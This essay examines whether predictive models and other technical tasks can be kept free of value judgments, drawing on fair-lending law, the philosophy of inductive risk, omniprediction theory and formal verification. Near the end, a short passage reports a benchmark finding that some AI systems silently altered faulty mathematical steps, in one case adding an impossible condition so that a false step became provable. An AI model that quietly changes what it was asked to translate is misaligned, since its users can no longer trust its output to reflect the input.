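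Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why numerical tests alone cannot remove this danger. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can write a rule that reproduces them and looks perfect. A court comparing two models after the fact has no fresh data to test them on, so it must judge whether the alternative model could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

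They also examine the defence that equal approval rates must reduce accuracy. Suppose two groups each have 500 applicants, and 400 in the first and 300 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Closing that gap takes at least 100 mistakes, such as refusing 100 good applicants from the first group, so no rule with equal approval rates can be more than 90% accurate. Few lenders can predict default that well, and for any less accurate model there is a more accurate rule with equal approval rates. But this proves only that someone who already knows who will repay, which lenders don't, could construct such a rule.

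In a practical test, Laufer and colleagues trained 100 models on random resamples of the same data and kept the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000, this reduced the gap on new data by about one percentage point for one type of model, whose performance slightly improved, and by 4.5 points for another. On the German data they found no significant reduction. For the first type of model, the one they kept had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time, so a lender searching in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory.

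Lenders' practice varies. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the organisation Upturn and academic researchers, draws on 35 interviews with people in the field. Some firms build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Others search much less thoroughly, and participants complained that regulators gave no precise guidance. The 1–2% tolerance is itself a judgment about how much performance to give up for a fairer model.

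Researchers also disagree on what counts as an alternative, so a model can pass one test and fail another. Gillis and colleagues compare refusals of creditworthy applicants, while Laufer and colleagues compare approval rates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

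Until July 2026, federal rules gave lenders a reason to run these searches for every kind of credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy's unequal effects even if it did not intend them. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule removing the test from Regulation B, and the rule has been in force since July 21.

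The bureau argued that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims, which are based on effects. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, and in the bureau's view it lacks the wording about consequences that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws. The point was already open to dispute. Gillis and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Court had accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but had never ruled on them under the credit law, where they rested on lower court decisions and the bureau's own earlier reading. Opponents have challenged the new rule in court. The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal.

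An engineer at a lender had the same technical task on July 22 as on July 20, with the same loan records, label, costs and set of near-equal models. If model 1 had a smaller gap between men and women than model 4 before the rule, it still did afterwards. But the rule changed whether federal credit law gave the lender a reason to prefer model 1. The lender could not have used more repayment data to determine which version of the regulation was right.

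One could fairly describe the change to Regulation B as adding a goal to the task and then withdrawing it, leaving the engineer to optimise whatever goal was in force. Sterkenburg similarly treats fairness criteria as part of stating the problem rather than solving it. But an added goal seldom leaves only one model. When Marx and colleagues used the gap in accuracy between African Americans and others to break the tie among models in the COMPAS data, 102 models still qualified.

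## Whether prediction can be separated from values

A bank could avoid setting a threshold by having its model report only each applicant's chance of default and letting loan officers decide whom to refuse. If this division of labour works, engineers can make predictions without judging how bad each kind of error is, and the people who use the predictions can apply their own values. Some proposals for safe AI rely on the same idea and would build systems that predict but never act. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can divide their work this way, and computer scientists have more recently proved theorems about when this division is possible for predictive models.

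### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set aside the usual reasons for saying that science involves values: people value having a science at all, they choose which problems to study, and scientists have human preferences. A defender of value-free science can grant all of this, because none of it concerns how a scientist should assess evidence. Rudner offered a different argument:

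1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

People would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statistical tests make explicit the decision about how sure to be. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that the usual levels became established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

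Rudner claimed that a full justification for accepting a hypothesis has to include a value judgment. He was not claiming that every scientist consciously weighs the harm of errors, which is a question for psychology and sociology. His claim therefore applies even to an engineer who leaves a classifier at its default threshold without thinking about patients.

### Jeffrey's proposal to report probabilities

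In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine give it a 0.1% chance of containing live virus. A doctor thinks injecting a child with contaminated vaccine is 10,000 times as bad as withholding a safe dose, and so should refuse any batch with a contamination risk above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. A vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys puts the ratio at 100, and so should refuse only batches with a risk above 1/101, or about 1%. So the doctor should reject this batch and the vet should use it.

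A scientist would mislead the doctor by declaring the batch safe and the vet by declaring it unsafe. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would not help, because it would be too strict for people with less at stake. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people use in many different decisions. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the 0.1% and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

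Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.1% means accepting another hypothesis, about that probability, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. He also admitted that his view hardly resembles ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. He wrote that these difficulties "may be fatal", but that they would not save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

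Someone who is uncertain about a probability can sometimes make a decision without accepting a particular figure. Suppose the laboratory thinks it equally likely that the chance of contamination is 0.05% or 0.15%. The expected harm of using the batch depends only on the average, 0.1%, so the doctor can decide without knowing which figure is right. Taken literally, the reply therefore fails for a decision like this one. But at some point the laboratory has to stop testing and publish a number. Likewise, an engineer who releases a model has to accept that its scores are close enough to calibrated, and how close they need to be depends on how they will be used. Scores that are half a percentage point too high matter a great deal to a doctor whose threshold is 1%, but hardly at all to one whose threshold is 50%.

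### Levi on the standards of inquiry

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both positions in 1960. According to *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982), Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, and that giving this up to keep values out of science would replace one mistake with another. He argued against the claim that the required strength of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his view, a person can accept a hypothesis with no practical aim, and so without deciding to act on it. Scientists who have committed themselves to the rules of scientific inference would then need no further value judgments to apply them.

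Audi defends a similar view with the example of the drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, because the evidence meets the usual scientific standard, and still oppose its general use until there are more tests. The scientist makes the first judgment as a scientist and the second as a responsible person. Adopting the usual standard involves an evaluation, but Audi argues that Rudner's paper doesn't show that this evaluation must be moral.

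However, it is hard to say what the rules of inference require. A rule of accepting every hypothesis with a probability of at least 99.9% leads to a paradox that Audi describes. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, a scientist who followed the rule would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Levi also left open in 1960 whether the rules set a single minimum probability or allow scientists to differ.

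*The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) explains why people might judge the same evidence differently even if they cared only about truth. Anyone who makes a judgment has to trade off believing true things against avoiding false beliefs. Both aims are epistemic, but epistemology does not say how much weight each should get. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall suspected that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, while most of his colleagues blamed excess acid. The evidence was inconclusive, and Marshall, whose research funding was running out, had more to gain from being right. His personal stakes help to explain why he was readier than others to believe that bacteria were the cause. But it was evidence that settled the matter, when Marshall drank a vial of the bacteria and became ill, and biopsies confirmed the cause.

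Levi's distinction answers Rudner's argument for much of science, since researchers studying a theory about ulcers can wait for better evidence. It works less well for a classifier in a clinic, because flagging a patient is an action with foreseeable harms, and the clinic can't wait for certainty before taking it.

### Values that enter before the probability

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) describes two such stages. Scientists decide how to record individual observations, such as whether a growth counts as a malignant tumour. They also choose assumptions for their statistical models, such as whether a chemical does harm at any dose or only above a threshold. In 2009 Douglas added that scientists have a moral responsibility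 to consider the harm their errors could do.

Her main example was animal testing of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Suppose 10 of 50 exposed rats have clearly malignant tumours and 5 have borderline ones. The cancer rate is 20% if a pathologist counts the borderline tumours as benign and 30% if they count them as malignant. Overestimating the danger may lead to needless regulation, while underestimating it may harm public health. A scientist who follows Jeffrey's advice and reports only a probability still has to compute it from one of these rates, so a judgment about which error is worse may already have influenced it.

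One response is to apply the advice at the earlier stage too. If the pathologist gives each borderline tumour a 50% chance of being malignant, the expected rate is 25%, and nobody has to put the doubtful cases in either category. Another is to hedge, as the philosopher Gregor Betz recommended in 2013. As Kaivanto and Steel summarise the proposal, scientists who qualify a claim enough can avoid judging how much certainty is enough. The toxicologist could report that the rate in these rats is "between 20% and 30%, depending on how one counts borderline tumours". This statement is so unlikely to be wrong that nobody needs to weigh that risk against the benefits of making it.

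Hedging makes a claim safer but less useful. If a regulator bans chemicals that cause cancer in more than 25% of rats, an estimate of 20% to 30% doesn't settle whether to ban the chemical. The regulator may then ask for a best estimate, which brings back the choice that the range avoided. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policy makers must make value judgments for practical reasons like this, because they have to communicate their results in a particular form.

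Whether values can affect a probability and how much they affect it are separate questions. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) recounts a dispute about climate models. Eric Winsberg argued that choices about how to build a model reflect value judgments about errors, which then influence estimates of how uncertain its predictions are. Wendy Parker replied that this exaggerates the influence of social values on those estimates. In the rat example, one can measure the influence by computing the rate both ways, but nobody can easily do this for a climate model with many interacting approximations.

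### The danger of wishful thinking

Critics of Rudner and Douglas also worry that scientists who let their values affect what they accept will come to believe what they would like to be true. Douglas tried to prevent this by distinguishing two roles for values. As Magnus explains, a scientist may consider how bad it would be to wrongly believe a chemical is safe, but not how pleasant it would be if the chemical were safe.

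Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, think this safeguard fails. They also argue that the possibility of error doesn't by itself show that science needs social values. If the evidence cannot settle a question, values don't settle it either, and disagreements about values may be harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence. They point out that a 5% significance level helps researchers decide whether an experiment detected an effect, whereas accepting a theory takes many kinds of evidence.

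People can observe Douglas's distinction, which rules out treating a hope as evidence, and still fall into wishful thinking, because the distinction does not determine whose losses count. A company that tests its own hiring software for discrimination would lose money if it wrongly concluded that the software discriminates. Because that loss would result from an error, the distinction allows the company to cite it as a reason to demand extremely strong evidence, and so to go on believing what suits it. Someone who counted the harm to job applicants would accept much weaker evidence.

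Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish whether evidence suffices for a scientific claim from whether it suffices for a practical decision. Their argument therefore allows values to influence a clinic's threshold. It also gives the clinic a reason to keep its scores separate from that threshold. If a doctor raised a patient's estimated risk because missing a cancer would be terrible, the doctor could no longer tell how likely the cancer was.

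### Karaca, Biddle and models that output only a score

Karaca applies the argument about errors to the training of classifiers. In his main example, a bank uses a linear model to approve or refuse loans. Training finds the weights and cut-off that minimize the total cost of errors. A bank that values security over risk-taking will treat a default as worse than a lost customer, and a bolder bank may do the reverse. Because the two banks assign different costs to these errors, training gives them different models. Karaca concludes that engineers have to make social value judgments to build a classifier, before anyone decides whether to accept it.

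The bank's model in this example outputs only yes or no, although Karaca mentions in a footnote that classifiers can also give probabilities. If it output probabilities, both banks could use the same model with different thresholds, as Elkan recommended. Karaca's conclusion does not hold for a model that estimates every applicant's risk correctly.

Real models are imperfect, and then the costs can matter even for a score. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.1 and 1. Suppose they come from a blood test, and the chance that a patient is ill is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂). A doctor with a threshold of t should flag the patient when

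x₁ > [t / (1 − t)] × x₂

At a threshold of 50%, the rule flags anyone whose x₁ is greater than x₂. At 10%, it flags anyone whose x₁ is greater than one-ninth of x₂. Both rules are linear, but they weight the measurements differently. An engineer who trained a linear model to treat both kinds of error as equally bad would get the score x₁ − x₂. The table shows this score applied to two patients.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Chance of illness | Score (x₁ − x₂) |
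|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.7% | −0.4 |
| Patient Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27.3% | −0.5 |

Q is more likely than P to be ill but has a lower score. A doctor with a threshold of 20% would want to flag Q and not P, but no cut-off on this score does that. The usual recalibration methods don't help, because they leave patients in the same order. The cost ratio used in training therefore limits what every later user can do, so Karaca's conclusion still holds for scores from a model too simple to fit the facts.

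According to Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Justin Biddle reached the broader conclusion in 2020 that there is no value-neutral way to build a model. He argued that engineers face unavoidable trade-offs in choosing data and in choosing among definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy together. The trade-off between definitions of fairness partly disappears if the model outputs only a score, because error rates depend on a threshold that the user sets. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that fairness conditions can conflict even for scores without a threshold, but someone who asks for probabilities has already chosen calibration over the other conditions. The trade-offs in choosing data remain, because every score depends on whose records the model learned from and what those records contain.

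Sullivan adds that people make value judgments about labels and about whether to accept a finished model. In one study of racial bias in American police stops, the records listed each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that someone else could judge race from the driver's licence photo instead, which might reduce errors. Deciding which label is accurate requires a view of what race is, even when a model reports a probability.

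To show how values affect whether people accept a model, Sullivan compares a neural network that detects melanoma in pictures of moles with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. The second network's makers presented its accuracy as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that people should demand more evidence before accepting that theory, because theories about reading character from faces have been used to justify racism and eugenics. Levi could have replied that the theory needs more evidence simply because it has little so far, whereas doctors already had good reasons to judge moles by their appearance. Both explanations seem right here, so the comparison does not show that the moral one is necessary.

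Researchers also draw general conclusions from scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a contest in which teams tried to predict how people's lives would turn out and mostly did poorly. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict may discourage useful policies, and the opposite mistake may encourage governments to waste money on algorithms that don't work. Even if every model in such a contest produced calibrated probabilities, people would still have to decide whether the results were strong enough to support a conclusion.

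### Omniprediction

In the example of patients P and Q, the engineer's choice of how much each kind of error matters made the score unsuitable for other users. Gopalan and colleagues showed how to avoid this problem for a wide range of such choices. In their example of a test for an infectious disease, people may use the same estimate of someone's risk to decide whether that person should go for a walk and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, where a mistake is much worse. New treatments may later change how much each error matters in ways that nobody could have foreseen during training.

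Their solution is an omnipredictor, a single model that users can adapt to many different losses without looking at the training data again. Let f(x) be the score of a person with features x, and let y be 1 if the person is ill and 0 if not. A loss ℓ(y, t) says how bad it is to take action t when the outcome is y. For each loss, a simple function k turns the score into an action. In the clinic, k flags everyone whose score is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The model f is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class of rival models if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every rival c in the class,

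average of ℓ(y, k(f(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε

where ε is a small error. In words, a user who treats the scores as true probabilities does almost as well as if an engineer had picked the best model in the class for that user's own costs.

The original theorem has three main conditions:

- The losses are convex, which means that taking the average of two actions is never worse than the average of their losses.
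- A small change in the action changes the loss by only a limited amount.
- The class is weakly learnable. If some model in it predicts the labels fairly well, an algorithm can find one that is at least slightly better than guessing.

Many common losses satisfy the first two conditions, including squared error and losses that weight false positives and false negatives by a fixed ratio. The omnipredictor need not belong to the class it is compared with. In the blood-test example, no single linear model is best for every threshold, but an omnipredictor can come close to the best result for each threshold by combining the two measurements in a more complicated way.

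### How multicalibration makes this possible

Gopalan and colleagues got their result from multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 to make predictions fairer to subgroups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are ill. Of the 1,000 people who have a parent with the disease, 40 (4%) are ill, compared with 60 (0.67%) of the other 9,000. A model that gives everyone a risk of 1% is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap.

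For omniprediction, Gopalan and colleagues state the condition in terms of models instead of groups. Among people with the same score, every rival model's output must have at most a tiny covariance with the outcome, so once the score is known, the rivals add almost no further information about who is ill.

It is easiest to see why this is enough when the condition holds exactly. Take all the people with a score of v, of whom a share v are ill, and any rival model c. Because c's actions have no covariance with the outcome, their average is the same among the ill as among the healthy. Call this average a. By convexity, replacing c's varied actions with a for everyone cannot raise the average loss, so

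average loss of c ≥ v × ℓ(1, a) + (1 − v) × ℓ(0, a)

The right-hand side is the loss from applying one particular action to everyone with this score. The function k gives the best single action for a group in which a share v are ill, so the loss from that action is no higher. The same argument works for every score, every rival and every convex loss. The training did not depend on which loss the user would choose.

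### Later results

Researchers have since relaxed the conditions. According to the 2023 paper *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, a stronger theorem needs only calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average for each group, but not at each score. The theorem also covers non-convex losses.

Omniprediction also takes less data than multicalibration. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) give methods for which the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε³ for multicalibration and 1/ε² for omniprediction, where ε is the error. For an error of 0.01, that is about a million examples compared with about 10,000, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Earlier methods that needed as little data gave randomised predictions, so two identical patients could get different scores by chance.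 Noarov and Roth proved that a model with fixed predictions can do equally well.

Tasks with many categories are harder. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) shows that a number of examples growing roughly as k × (1/ε)^(k+1) is enough for k categories and an error of ε. With an error of 0.1, this expression is about 2,000 for two categories and 5 million for five. A better method might need fewer examples, but for now the guarantee is most practical for yes-or-no outcomes.

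*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that a standard recalibration method is an omnipredictor in a limited sense. The method sorts people by their old score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the rate of illness falls as the score rises. The new scores do about as well as the best adjustment that keeps people in the same order, however the user weighs different errors. An engineer can therefore use the method to correct a model whose scores are all too high, but not one that wrongly ranks patient P above patient Q.

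### What an omnipredictor takes as given

Omniprediction is the strongest technical support for Jeffrey's proposal. It keeps the threshold and the relative severity of errors out of training, even when the model is imperfect. An engineer can build an omnipredictor without knowing whether a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms or 99. For the losses that the theorem covers, this answers Karaca's argument.

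The guarantee applies only after someone has chosen a label. An omnipredictor trained on medical spending would serve every user who cares about spending, however they weighed the errors. It would still underestimate how ill Black patients were in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The guarantee is also specific to a population, and no longer applies without a correction if a hospital moves the model to a place where the disease is rarer.

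An omnipredictor is guaranteed only to do as well as the best model in a chosen class, so the choice of class matters. If the class contains only rules that treat everyone alike, a model that gives all 10,000 people a risk of 1% is a perfect omnipredictor. It does as well as the best of those rules, whatever weight each kind of error gets, but it is useless for finding the people with an affected parent. Engineers usually choose a class for epistemic reasons, such as how much data they have, and Sterkenburg emphasises reasons of this kind against Johnson. But a class that ignores some group's symptoms gives that group a weaker guarantee.

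Choosing which features a model uses can also involve a value judgment. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that a probability, such as a person's chance of finding a job, depends on which facts the model uses and on data about other people, and is not a property of that person. For example, a model that leaves out family history might give someone whose parent had a disease a 1% risk of developing it, while a model that includes family history gives 4%. Both models can be calibrated. The second is more informative, but recording family history takes time and intrudes on privacy, so a hospital has to decide whether the improvement is worth it.

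The same paper explains that a clinic can add up calibrated scores to predict how many of the people it flags are ill and the total benefit of following them all up. This is a good reason to use calibrated scores in planning, even if no individual has a single true risk.

The basic guarantee also applies only to losses that users can add up person by person. A lender may want to keep the gap between men's and women's refusal rates small, but that gap depends on everyone's decisions together. Some later work covers losses that depend on a person's features, such as a larger loss for missing an illness in a child. This lets users state more of their values after training, provided the engineer recorded the features those values concern.

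### Whether users can act on a probability

*A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) suggests that the habit of asking models for categories comes from tasks such as telling cats from dogs, where each category has one obvious response. But a doctor who suspects a disease might, for example, treat now, order a test or wait. The paper recommends reporting probabilities and combining them with the value of each outcome to choose an action, which it says takes very little computing.

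Separating prediction from values can require more of the user. A doctor who sees a score of 8.3% has to know whether it is a probability, whether it is accurate for this hospital's patients, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model could not assume that its score was a probability or that it was accurate for their patients. People also make mistakes when they calculate probabilities such as a positive predictive value. They may still be able to use a probability that a model has calculated, but they may not notice when a score is misleading.

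Magnus describes users who cannot judge the risk of error even in principle. A program's maker may keep its workings secret, and a hospital technician may follow standard procedures for blood tests without knowing what trade-offs the procedures' designers made. The results then reflect other people's values, possibly those of designers who left long ago. Magnus uses Per Wikman-Svahn's term "value inertia" for the way old judgments persist in conventions and instruments.

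A model's users may also have no time to decide about each case. Meta's filters handle too many posts for anyone to read each one's probability and weigh the harm of leaving it up. An organisation in this position needs a fixed rule for turning scores into actions. Its engineers can leave the relative weight of wrongful removals and missed violations out of the model, but someone has to put it into the rule before the filter runs.

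## Whether any task is free of value judgments

Most of the tasks discussed so far involve decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a scan, so values naturally play a part in them. The claim that every task involves value judgments is much stronger. A fair test uses tasks where the claim seems least likely to be true, such as sorting a list or proving a theorem.

One way to test whether a task involves value judgments is to ask whether two informed people with different values would want different outputs from the same inputs. Both must accept the task as stated, which excludes someone who thinks chess is a waste of time or who wants to let a child win. How they plan to use the output matters only if it changes which output they want. A charity and a burglar would want the same sorted list of addresses, even though they might use it differently.

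### Six tasks that look neutral

A program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest has only one correct output, whatever anyone values. But sorting people by a number can require a value judgment. Suppose a program ranks job applicants by test score, and 40 of them tie for the last 10 interviews. The instruction to sort by score doesn't determine the order of those 40. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so if the file was alphabetical, the 10 whose names come first get the interviews. Someone who thinks a lottery should break ties would want a different list.

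Proving a stated theorem leaves less room for disagreement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Claude's proof is 13 million lines long, while Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true may prefer to read Wiles. But that preference reflects an epistemic value, and either proof completes the task.

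In chess, a program may have to choose between a risky move and a safe one.

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Average points (1, ½, 0) | Average points (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky move | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 | 1.80 |
| Safe move | 35% | 63% | 2% | 0.665 | 1.68 |

The safe move is slightly better under the usual scoring, but the risky one is better under football's scoring, which a few chess tournaments have used. The instruction to win doesn't specify how much a draw is worth. But if one move wins by force, it is best under both systems.

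Predicting a protein's structure means working out the shape a chain of amino acids folds into. A drug designer and an evolutionary biologist would both want an exact prediction, but they may care about different errors. CASP, the main contest in the field, uses a score that averages the percentages of the chain within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Suppose one prediction puts 90% of the chain within 1 ångström and the rest more than 8 away, for a score of 90. Another puts half the chain within 1 ångström and all of it within 2, for a score of 87.5. If the first prediction's misplaced 10% is the pocket where a drug would bind, the drug designer should prefer the second, despite its lower score.

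A farmer about to cut hay and a gardener deciding whether to water would both want an accurate probability of rain. If their weather app shows only a sun or an umbrella, they may want it to switch to the umbrella at different probabilities. They might also disagree about how much water counts as rain, but forecasters can report the chances of several amounts.

Reading handwritten digits is uncontroversial when the digit is clear. When a scrawl could be a 1 or a 7, a post office may accept the program's best guess, because a misread code usually only delays a letter, but a bank reading the amount on a cheque should ask a clerk to check it. Whose handwriting the developers collected also matters. Sterkenburg mentions that LeCun's team found their digit reader failing on writing styles missing from its training images.

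### How certainty reduces disagreement

Much of the disagreement in these examples exists only because the program may be wrong. The threshold formula shows how quickly this disagreement shrinks as predictions improve. If a person has probability p of being ill, a clinic should flag them when a miss is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm.

| Chance that the person is ill | Flag if a miss is more than this many times as bad as a false alarm |
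|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

At a probability of 99.9%, only someone who thinks a false alarm is more than 999 times as bad as a miss would leave the person unflagged, and hardly anyone thinks that when a false alarm leads to a follow-up scan. At 30%, a doctor who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm should not flag the person, but one who thinks it is three times as bad should, and two sensible doctors could easily differ by that much.

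Sterkenburg recounts Johnson's example of a program that detects human shapes. People would accept a less accurate program for switching on an office light than for preventing a self-driving car from hitting someone. If a shape has a 30% chance of being a person, the light can stay off but the car should brake. At 99.9%, the light should come on too. The example shows that a decision can depend on values without being controversial, since nearly everyone would want the car to brake in both cases.

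We can also count the decisions a disagreement affects. In the 10,000-person example, suppose one doctor thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 100 times as bad. Their thresholds for flagging someone are about 9% and 1%. If everyone in each of the three score groups had the group's average risk, both doctors would flag the 268 people at 26% and clear the 8,920 at 0.1%. They would disagree only about the 812 people at 2.5%, or 8% of the total. If a better test gave everyone a risk either above 99.9% or below 0.1%, the doctors would agree about whom to flag, even though they still disagreed about how bad a miss is. But if that test were painful or expensive, they might disagree about whether to use it.

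A small chance of error can matter when the error would be terrible. Suppose an early-warning system gives a 99.9% chance that enemy missiles are on their way. A commander should still hold fire if retaliating by mistake would be more than 999 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, and many people would say it is.

Certainty also doesn't resolve disagreements about evaluative labels such as "toxic", which can remain even when all the facts are known.

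### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a piece of software has a certain property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. A separate program checks proofs of this kind, so two people with opposite values would have to accept the same ones. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

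Even with a formal proof, someone has to choose what to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it fails. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux.

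The project started from fuzz tests, so it adopted the test writers' view of what counts as a failure. A library that never crashes can still reveal a user's data or reject names with accents. Someone who worries more about privacy than crashes would have wanted a proof of a different property, and someone who processes long videos would have wanted a higher limit than 64 MB. Both would be disagreeing with the choice of what to prove, since the proofs are correct. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications of properties that Claude could not prove, which lets outsiders see more of what the project was trying to guarantee.

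Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before proving anything, an engineer has to decide which property matters, such as handling requests in order of arrival or preventing one stalled program from holding up the rest. This may be a purely technical choice for a queue of print jobs, but if the queue is for buying concert tickets, serving people in order of arrival is a matter of fairness.

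A specification can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to values. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, of the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The third reverses the order of "for every" and "there is", which leaves only the trivial claim that each value of the function is no greater than some value. All three are well-formed Lean statements, so the software accepts them as translations.

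*FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems that translate mathematics in this way, using 12,784 reasoning steps and deliberately altered versions of them. Some systems silently corrected errors instead of translating them. Among the systems trained specially for the task, those better at translating correct reasoning were more likely to do this. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus quote, the input was the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). One system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. People would want to fix this error whatever their values, but they might never agree on whether privacy or reliability matters more.

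Formal verification makes it easier to find where such choices enter. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Anyone looking for value judgments can skip the proof and read only the trusted lines, much of which just describe how a chip carries out instructions. One of the proved properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. A detective might wish Signal lacked this property but would have no reason to doubt the proof.

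### Longino's case against neutral simplicity

Sorting and proof-checking are unusual because the inputs fully determine whether an answer is correct. In most reasoning, the evidence doesn't settle the conclusion, so people also rely on criteria such as simplicity to choose among theories. Longino argues that these criteria aren't value-neutral, and her argument is the best philosophical support for the view that every task involves value judgments.

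Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) gives an example from economics. Standard models treat a household as a single actor whose head decides for everyone, and assume that the other members want what the head wants. A feminist model that gives each member separate interests is less simple because it contains more kinds of actor. When both models fit the data equally well, simplicity is grounds for rejecting the feminist one only if someone shows that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Without such an argument, Longino writes, "metaphysics and method are operating in the service of politics". The simpler model hides conflicts within families and encourages officials to design welfare policy around a male head of household.

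People also disagree about what simplicity is. Ward, in *Disagreement and Values in Science*, describes a monkey that hides food out of a rival's sight. Some psychologists think the simplest explanation is that the monkey has learned from past rewards to use that spot. Others find it simpler to suppose that monkeys, like humans, understand what others know, because this avoids assuming a large mental gap between closely related species. Views about the moral status of animals may influence which explanation a researcher prefers. Scientists also disagree about how closely a theory must fit the data. In a survey by Samuel Schindler that Ward discusses, 48% of natural scientists agreed that a theory must not conflict with any relevant data, and 44% disagreed. Ward finds it hard to deny that non-epistemic values explain some disagreements of this kind.

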